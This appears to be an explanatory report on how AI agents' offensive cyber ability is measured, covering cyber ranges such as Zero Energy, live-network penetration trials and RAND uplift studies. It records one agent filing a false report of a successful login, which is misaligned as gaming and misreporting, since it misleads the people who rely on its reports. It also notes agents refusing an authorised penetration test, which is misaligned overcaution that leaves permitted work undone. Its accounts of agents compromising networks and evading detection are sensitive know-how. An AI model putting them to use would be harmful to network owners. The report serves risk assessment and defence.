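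Testers need to read transcripts even when the automatic checks run in a separate container, as in Terminal-Bench. Transcripts also reveal honest mistakes in the test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists faulty tools, tasks and connections to the model among the problems reviewers can find. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study based on 6,390 test records, finds that refusals and tool faults can affect results.

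### The joint testing exercise

National AI safety institutes and other government bodies have tried to find out which test settings affect scores most. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two unnamed open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, an easier CTF set. The standard setup allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

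Most of the changes made little difference to scores. Neither giving the agent new instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect, though agents worked much less efficiently with a tool missing. Without the tool for running Python programs, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and Model F used about 120 times as many.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only Model E, though the closing summary names Model F, apparently by mistake. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. More attempts per task made the results more certain, with little benefit beyond about five.

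Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million produced almost no new successes on Cybench, which seems to conflict with AISI's findings. The model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, and it often repeated a plan that had already failed. An agent that runs out of tokens may therefore have failed for another reason, and testers need to raise the limit to find out.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that E and F were weak models. Each solved about a tenth of Cybench or less, while AISI's largest gains came from newer models that could make use of a long attempt. Seah and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for more capable models.

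Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores too. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other affected tasks could still be solved another way, so the percentages don't show how many failures the faults caused.

Seah and colleagues recommend running short trials to find good settings for each model, setting the token limit above the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task is solvable. Choosing settings for each model is better for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and is necessary for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve. But it makes models harder to compare, so ranking them requires identical settings.

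### What to check beside a published score

Six details make a score much easier to interpret:

- The version of the benchmark, including any repairs or removed tasks.
- The harness, and whether the models being compared all used the same one.
- The limits on tokens, time and hardware. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is a minimum.
- The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or counts any success. It also matters whether the agent learned that an answer was wrong and could try again.
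- The safeguards in place and the number of refusals.
- Internet access, and whether anyone read the transcripts for cheating and known answers.

Published results seldom include all six. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 gives the harness, date and margin of error for each entry, and its instructions specify five attempts per task. It has no column for the token budget or refusals, so a low score could result from a weak model, a small token budget or the model refusing tasks.

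## Attacks on simulated networks

An isolated security task ends once the agent has exploited one target. A cyber range has several connected machines, and exploiting one of them is often only the first step. A password found on one machine may give access to another, so the agent has to remember what it has learned, decide where to go next and recover when something fails.

Even a small chance of failure at each step makes a long attack unlikely to succeed. If an attack has 32 independent steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, it finishes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). If the agent notices every failure and gets one more independent try, its chance of completing each step rises to 99%, and it finishes about 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how success on a range could go from rare to common after a modest improvement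 in recovering from mistakes. Terminal tasks require the same ability. In most of the failed attempts that the Terminal-Bench team described in its first release, the agent missed an error or didn't switch to another tool.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and neither has active defenders. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

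Models released up to February 2026 finished neither range. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps. The paper estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole range. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the work, so a count of steps makes a model look closer to finishing than it is. On Cooling Tower, the newest of these models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

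Mythos Preview changed this in April 2026. AISI has since tested a version of the model saved later in its development.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No success reported |

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, notes that the newer results came only about a month after the model's launch. AISI concludes that a large change in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

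Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a difference at least as large as three successes versus six would occur about 37% of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before. For GPT-5.5, gentic.news reports a slightly lower figure from AISI's earlier test, two successes in ten, but chance could easily explain the difference.

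Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI found that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing sections, so it never showed what it could do with the industrial equipment.

### More tokens, more steps

A larger token budget helps on ranges much as it does on isolated tasks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found a log-linear pattern, in which each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

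average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

The constants a and b differ from model to model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with up to 100 million, according to AISI, so b was about 6.

An attacker needs money but no particular skill to exploit this pattern, because they only have to let the agent run longer. But if the pattern continued at six more steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps on average.

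Newer models completed more steps with the same number of tokens. With a 100-million-token budget, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the limit. That gain was about as large as the gain from giving Opus 4.6 ten times the tokens. The improvement since 2024 is larger still. GPT-4o, released that year, averaged only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens.

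### Attacks with only a command shell

If a model's ability to attack a network comes from its terminal skill, a more skilled model should depend less on specialised software. Anthropic came close to testing this when it compared two generations of Claude on a simulated network based on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. It gave the models either a plain command shell with standard security tools or Incalmo, a toolkit that handles the technical details of an attack so that the model only has to choose among broad actions.

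With only the shell, the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, examined its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without finding the target network. With the toolkit, the same model took data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials with only the shell.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that the older model could plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and independence to carry it out. Irregular's 2025 analysis described nearly the opposite: models were good at tactics and poor at strategy. The toolkit may explain the conflict, because it reduced the attack to a short menu of actions, which also made planning easier. Sonnet 3.5's success with the toolkit therefore doesn't show that the model could have planned the attack in a shell, where it would have had thousands of options.

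The improvement also took security knowledge as well as terminal skill, because Sonnet 4.5 had to recognise the old, well-documented flaw behind the Equifax breach and reproduce a known way to exploit it. The model succeeded in only two of five attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Without the toolkit, it could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges that Anthropic tested.

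Scores on early tests of network attacks partly reflected the quality of the toolkit. As models come to need only a shell, the same setup can serve for both terminal work and attacks, and the skills that a terminal benchmark measures account for more of the outcome.

### AgentCyberRange and CyScenarioBench

AISI keeps its ranges private, so others cannot easily reproduce its results. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) is an open alternative with two parts. In the first, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which are common entry points to a network. In the second, agents start from an entry point and try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of these networks include decoys, security software or a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour.

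GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more detailed hints, such as which web pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out, those rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

These scores are low compared with GPT-5.5's results on other benchmarks. It scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with OpenAI's own harness, and Dhakal and colleagues found that it solved 92.3% of the web challenges in the XBOW benchmark with Codex. Part of the gap comes from having to search for weaknesses. An XBOW challenge has a planted weakness and a definite goal, whereas the agent in the harder setting of AgentCyberRange gets only a web address and has to work out where the application might be weak. Hints doubled the success rate on web tasks, so this search was a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed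 two-thirds of the tasks with hints.

The web score probably understates how often the agent could break in. The benchmark's stated size of 266 equals the number of vulnerabilities plus the number of internal machines, so each vulnerability seems to count as one task. Each application has about seven vulnerabilities, and an intruder may need only one. An agent that found a single usable flaw in every application would score about 14%, close to GPT-5.5's result, and could have a way into all 15. The score doesn't distinguish between successes spread out like this and successes concentrated in a few easy applications.

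Liu and colleagues also found problems that a resolution rate would not show. The agents got different results on repeated runs, set off decoys, and left warning signs for defenders.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* puts more emphasis on coordinating an attack. Irregular studies real incidents, maps the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new private environments around those decisions. The scenarios can include monitoring tools that respond to the agent, simulated employees who vary in caution, and recorded meetings that contain useful information. The benchmark distinguishes between taking a single action, following one branch of an attack, and running a whole campaign with several possible routes.

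This design can show where an attack fails. For example, a model might lose track of which machines it controls or keep trying a route that can no longer work. Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks hide such failures and therefore underestimate the risk. But the failures suggest that these tests overestimate it, because a model that passes every separate task but can't combine them will look more dangerous than it is. Irregular's description of the benchmark explains the method but gives no model scores. Irregular also acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up are still coarse, and that the scenarios don't fully cover several agents working together.

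### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no deliberately planted route to compromise for a model to find, whereas The Last Ones does. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated security software.

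The agents had to gain administrative control of the research area, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond that goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

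Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this one network, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, so comparing the fastest run with those five months, as some coverage did, doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

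The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The network had no planted route to find and the models had no internet access, so they could not look up a solution. Their success is therefore harder to attribute to memorised answers than Sonnet 4.5's success on the Equifax range.

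Several features of the test made the attack easier than AISI intended or than a real attacker might find it:

- AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards.
- The range had automated security software, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network.
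- Some built-in Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The main limitation of the result is that the models started with a foothold in the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Until then, the evidence covers only what the models can do once they have some access.

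The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the agents less to navigate but could have made the attack harder by leaving fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it did not test how much a human guide would have helped and, as Zorz reports, it thinks a better harness or a larger budget could also have improved the results.

In AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved. It found that the older model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two findings can both be correct if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, where some defences were off and the attacker started inside the network.

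### Terminal scores and the Zero Energy result

The three models tested on Zero Energy all have scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The scores for Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Snorkel AI and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra from Artificial Analysis, so differences in settings could affect the comparison. The table also includes Irregular's results on isolated security tasks for Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
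|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Isolated network attacks | 94% | 100% | – |
| Isolated vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | – |
| Isolated evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | – |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | None solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |

The terminal scores correctly rank Sol last, but this is only weak support for the terminal signal, because a random ranking of three models would do the same one time in three. As in the earlier comparison with ExploitBench, the models also share a developer and differ in age.

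Terminal-Bench scores gave little indication that a 21-point gap would correspond to the difference between never succeeding on the range and always succeeding. The people who built the range didn't foresee this either. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Such a jump is unsurprising in hindsight, because small gains in reliability compound over the many steps of a long attack. But predicting when it will happen would require knowing how reliable a model must be to get through a particular network.

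The two Astra models were only 6 points apart on the terminal benchmark, less than the standard error of about 8 points if the results were independent. Zero Energy couldn't distinguish them by success rate either. They differed greatly in efficiency, which a resolution rate doesn't measure. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third of the other model's time and cost about two-fifths as much.

The terminal benchmark gave a clearer warning than some of the security tests. Sol had already scored 94% on Irregular's isolated network attacks, which left almost no room to show that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was much better. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was hard enough to separate the two models, but a security test of similar difficulty, OpenAI's set of recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, separated them more sharply. Astra's odds of success on that test were 5 to 11 times Sol's, depending on which of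 Sol's two runs is used, compared with 2.3 times on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Terminal scores fail most plainly as a signal of evasion ability. GPT-6 Astra's terminal score was 21 points above Sol's, but it scored only one point higher on Irregular's evasion tasks. Zero Energy would not have exposed this weakness because it had no security team to notice the attack. Models with higher terminal scores may therefore be better at taking over unmonitored networks but no better at avoiding detection.

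A stricter test would use models from other developers, which AISI expects to try on its ranges. Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro score about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If terminal scores predict success at this kind of attack across developers, both models should be able to solve Zero Energy under the same conditions. Repeated failures by either would show that something else sets the Astra models apart.

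## Tests on production software and live networks

AISI built Zero Energy for testing, and no security team was defending it. A real intruder faces systems that other people built and use every day, and that someone may be monitoring. Few published tests come close to those conditions, and none appears to include them all.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

Every Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, so a solution always exists. An intruder has no such guarantee and can spend days on a system with no usable weakness. Zero Energy had no planted route, so it did not guarantee a solution either, but both Astra models still succeeded. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also offers no guarantee, because it tests models on real phones, databases and other products. Models have solved some of its challenges but not others.

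An intruder also has to get into the network, but the models started with some access to it on The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. FrontierCyber includes challenges that start from outside, in some cases with only the ability to send a text message to a phone, but Irregular hasn't published success rates for them.

Once inside, the intruder may face defenders who can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or repair the weakness, so being noticed can end the attack. On most benchmarks, an agent can fail repeatedly without consequence. AgentCyberRange put a monitoring operator on some of its networks, and the agents it tested set off decoys and left warning signs. Irregular's isolated evasion tasks test more directly whether a model can avoid notice, and even GPT-6 Astra scored only about half marks on them.

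Real networks are untidy. Old machines run beside new ones, staff alter settings, and updates close weaknesses overnight. Zorz notes that Zero Energy had none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations. The best published evidence from an untidy network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents and professionals on a university network with about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices).

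An intruder has no automatic way to check whether an attack has worked or whether any vulnerabilities are left to find. On the university network, OpenAI's Codex treated the task as finished in under 20 minutes, while the professionals kept finding vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues had permission to test the computer science networks of a large research university. They recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The professionals and the AI agents used the same kind of virtual machine and had an account with a student's permissions.

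The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate component checks findings before the agent submits them. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other used several supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Participants earned more points for vulnerabilities that were more serious or harder to find and exploit. The table shows the five agents that found any vulnerabilities, with the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals for comparison.

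| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

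The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since the agent would have come second if ranked only by seriousness, and third if ranked only by difficulty or only by the number of valid reports.

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still studying the network. MAPTA had done well on the XBOW web challenges and Incalmo on the simulated Equifax network, both more controlled settings. Incalmo's fixed plan of tasks probably helped on the Equifax network, but it was too rigid for a network its designers had not prepared it for.

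Cybench scores predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference of about one challenge. On the live network, it scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep track of long work, which matters little on a short puzzle. GPT-5 also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, yet on the live network the version of ARTEMIS with Sonnet 4 sub-agents did better than the all-GPT-5 version. The two versions also had different supervising models, and each ran only once, so the better result may not be due to Sonnet 4.

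Working through a command line hurt the agents in one case and helped them in another. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious vulnerability on a Windows machine that they operated through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported minor faults in the same system and moved on. Six professionals found a vulnerability in a server with a modern web page, but none found the same vulnerability in an older server whose page would not load in their browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the older server from the command line and exploited it. A terminal benchmark would measure this strength but not the weakness with graphical interfaces.

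ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel. One professional noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, while others reported it.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than the professionals'. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 27 of the agents' 41 (66%). In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. An automatic checker would reject such a claim, but an intruder on a real network who believed it would plan the next stage of the attack around access they didn't have.

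To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some vulnerabilities, Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail about four of them. It then found each one at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Hints also helped on AgentCyberRange's web tasks, which supports the same interpretation.

The paper highlights a version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the researcher who watched every run or the time people spent checking invalid reports.

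The study was more realistic than a test on a simulated network, but it was easier than a real intrusion because participants did not have to avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, and participants lost no points for being noticed. The network also had plenty of vulnerabilities, and every professional found at least one that gave system or administrator-level access. The agents' results might be quite different on a better-protected network. They might also be quite different with current models, since all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

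### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber is designed to keep the realism of a live system while giving every model the same test. Each challenge fixes the system, goal and starting position, but the model chooses how to reach the goal. For example, a model might start with access to a phone's browser and have to reach the owner's contacts. Where possible, Irregular keeps the protections that make a product hard to attack in practice. The model has to recover a flag to prove it succeeded.

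When a test has no planted flaw, a failure is hard to interpret, because the model may be too weak or the system may have no weakness that anyone could reach from that starting position. Irregular therefore estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance, from factors such as the system's complexity, the strength of its protections and how closely other researchers have already examined it. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from easy to elite, partly by judgement, and compares the predicted difficulty with models' performance across the whole set. A single failure is weak evidence, but a model that solves most medium challenges and no elite ones has a fairly clear limit.

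Irregular also looks for partial progress. In some phone challenges, it installs an app with an unusual name that the browser should not be able to access. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed a protection, even if it never reaches the goal.

In the early results, models found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real products, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. This is strong evidence of discovery, because nobody had published the flaws for a model to memorize. In one phone challenge, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information. Irregular also reports measurable improvement from one generation of models to the next in independent model families. But it hasn't published scores for named models, so readers can't yet check whether models with higher scores on terminal benchmarks do better on these tests.

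Comparing models over time will be difficult even with scores. A vulnerability that a model had to discover in June may be public by September, or an update may have removed it. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they test exploit development instead of discovery.

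### Working exploits for Firefox

Epoch AI tested exploit development on Firefox, a browser that more than 200 million people use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six recent versions of the browser without human input, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A web page that the model built could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker.

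GLM 5.3 worked in an offline sandbox and did not have to discover the flaws. It started from security fixes that developers had published before the update reached users, as they often do. These fixes were good evidence that a weakness existed, which FrontierCyber's main challenges don't provide. The test also left out the rest of a real attack, such as getting someone to visit the page and avoiding any security software on their computer.

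These conditions still resemble some real attacks. Published fixes are available to everyone, so an attacker would have the same head start. An attacker can also reuse a working exploit on many people who haven't yet received the update, which spreads the $1,000 cost over many potential victims. The number of potential victims falls as more people receive the update.

Epoch AI could not reproduce the result on Google Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting or a stronger model might change that. The failure suggests that results on one product may not generalise to another, even when both do the same job.

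### Noise, detection and response

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy (leaving many traces that could alert a defender) and fairly easy to detect. At the time, a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, and no public model could finish one.

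The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the same day as the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main conclusions. The NCSC cautions that the results don't prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet recognised security standards. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

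Between March and December, the NCSC greatly raised its estimate of what models can break into but still expected their attacks to be visible. The test results are compatible with both views, since GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at taking over a network but did not have a similar lead in evading detection. The evidence on visibility is thinner because few tests reward agents for avoiding detection, so some of the visible activity may come from agents that had no reason to hide.

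An attack that defenders can detect may still succeed if they respond too slowly. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* is the closest thing to a published test against a working security team. In the consulting firm's research, a traditional team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while an autonomous attacking system took control of the whole network in six minutes. These figures come from research for a product that simulates AI attackers, so Booz Allen has an interest in making human response look slow. They also compare only durations, so they don't show how the attacking system would have performed once the defenders began to act.

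On Zero Energy, a harder network, even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took more than five hours. A team with the same 45-minute response time could have intervened before the end if anything had raised an alert in the first four and a half hours. The median run took about three times as long, which would have left far more time. Strong protections can therefore help even when they don't stop a model, because they give defenders more time to notice it.

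FrontierCyber may eventually provide better evidence. Irregular says it could add challenges in which a model must reach its goal without triggering certain alerts. A full test would also need to include defenders who can change the network during the attack and report how often the agent still succeeds.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability by removing obstacles such as defenders. The risk of being noticed compounds over a long attack, as does the risk of making a mistake. If each step of a 20-step attack had an independent 10% chance of provoking a response that ended the attack, an agent that always completes the attack in an undefended simulation would succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

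Security analyst Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, makes a similar point about a Booz Allen benchmark on which Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra reliably take over a simulated Windows network. Sanabria assumes the network had no active defenders, and warns that a high score doesn't mean a model can hack any company. David Slater, whose company Armadin builds attacking AI agents to test clients' defences, told Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that researchers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater had good reason to distrust benchmark scores, since Armadin's own agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

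Short time limits cause the opposite error, understating what a model can do. Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of work, while most professional penetration tests last one to two weeks and a patient intruder can take much longer. A ten-hour limit on Zero Energy would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, all of which succeeded.

Many real attacks are also simpler than the puzzles. Sanabria argues that criminals want easy money rather than a challenge, and that flaws several years old still work for them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks was new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that even the models that accidentally reached real systems during developers' tests mostly got in by basic means,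 such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A model that fails on hard exploit-development tasks may therefore be good enough for common attacks, where much of the work is running existing tools and reading their output, both ordinary terminal skills.

Which error matters more depends on the attacker. A spy who needs data from one well-defended ministry has to overcome every obstacle that the benchmarks leave out, so benchmark scores probably overstate the danger. A criminal who will take money from anyone can skip the difficult targets. If a model had a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation, and the attempts were independent, it would have a more than 99% chance of getting into at least one of 100. The criminal would lose little if most of the others noticed the attempts, unless the defenders shared what they had seen quickly enough to protect the rest.

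## What people gain, and who has access

A criminal who relies on old flaws and existing tools still has to know how to use them. Researchers have begun to test how much AI helps people with and without that knowledge.

### How a trial measures uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers give two similar groups of people the same tasks and let only one group use AI. Assigning people at random keeps the groups similar, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. The basic measure is

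uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

Researchers can also compare times, which captures the benefit to someone who would have succeeded anyway.

A model's solo score differs from how much people gain by using the model. Suppose an agent working alone solves 60% of a set of tasks. The invented figures below show what three groups might achieve with the same underlying model.

| Who attempts the tasks | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
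|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who ask a chatbot for advice | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Novices who hand the whole task to an agent | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Professionals who use an agent | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The model's solo score is 60% throughout, but uplift ranges from 5 to 55 points, depending on what people could already do and how much of the work they give to the model. The solo score is a good guide to uplift only for people who could do almost nothing unaided and who give the model all of the work.

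A model's performance alone can differ from what people achieve with its help, as a trial in biology shows. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models did significantly better on nearly all tasks than those with only the internet, and beat experts on several benchmarks. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them.

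### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial of this kind for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. They included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half had AI access. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and formed three complete attack chains.

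The estimated effects of AI access on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

These results don't rule out a substantial benefit for novices. If half the participants were novices and all of them attempted the easiest chain, each group would have had about 39 novices, and the 95% margin of error would have been around 20 points. The true uplift could then have been anywhere from nothing to almost 40 points. Detecting an 18-point gain reliably would have taken around 240 novices.

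Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so completion rates can't show whether AI helped people get further on them. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons include only people who finished, so they would understate AI's benefit if AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up.

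Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with AI access, lost time because they needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same challenges with an agent

A second RAND study, published in June 2026, reached a much more alarming conclusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while people in the first study had eight hours. Solving the whole set cost less than $20.

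The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened mainly when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had been too difficult for both novices and fairly technical users.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. The first compared people with and without 2025 chatbots. The second measured what newer models could do almost alone, and RAND didn't recruit new participants to test whether novices would get the same results. Since unaided novices almost never completed the harder challenges, their uplift would be close to the agent's solo score if they handed it the task. A large uplift is therefore likely on these challenges, but nobody has measured it.

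A novice might still do worse than RAND's researchers, who had designed the challenges and so knew that a solution existed and could recognise success. A novice might accept a false report that the attack had worked, or give up after the first failure.

The test setup may also have made the agent faster. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. They don't say that this happened often, but where it did, the second model's result overstates what it could have done on a fresh system. The systems also had no active defenders, who might use AI themselves.

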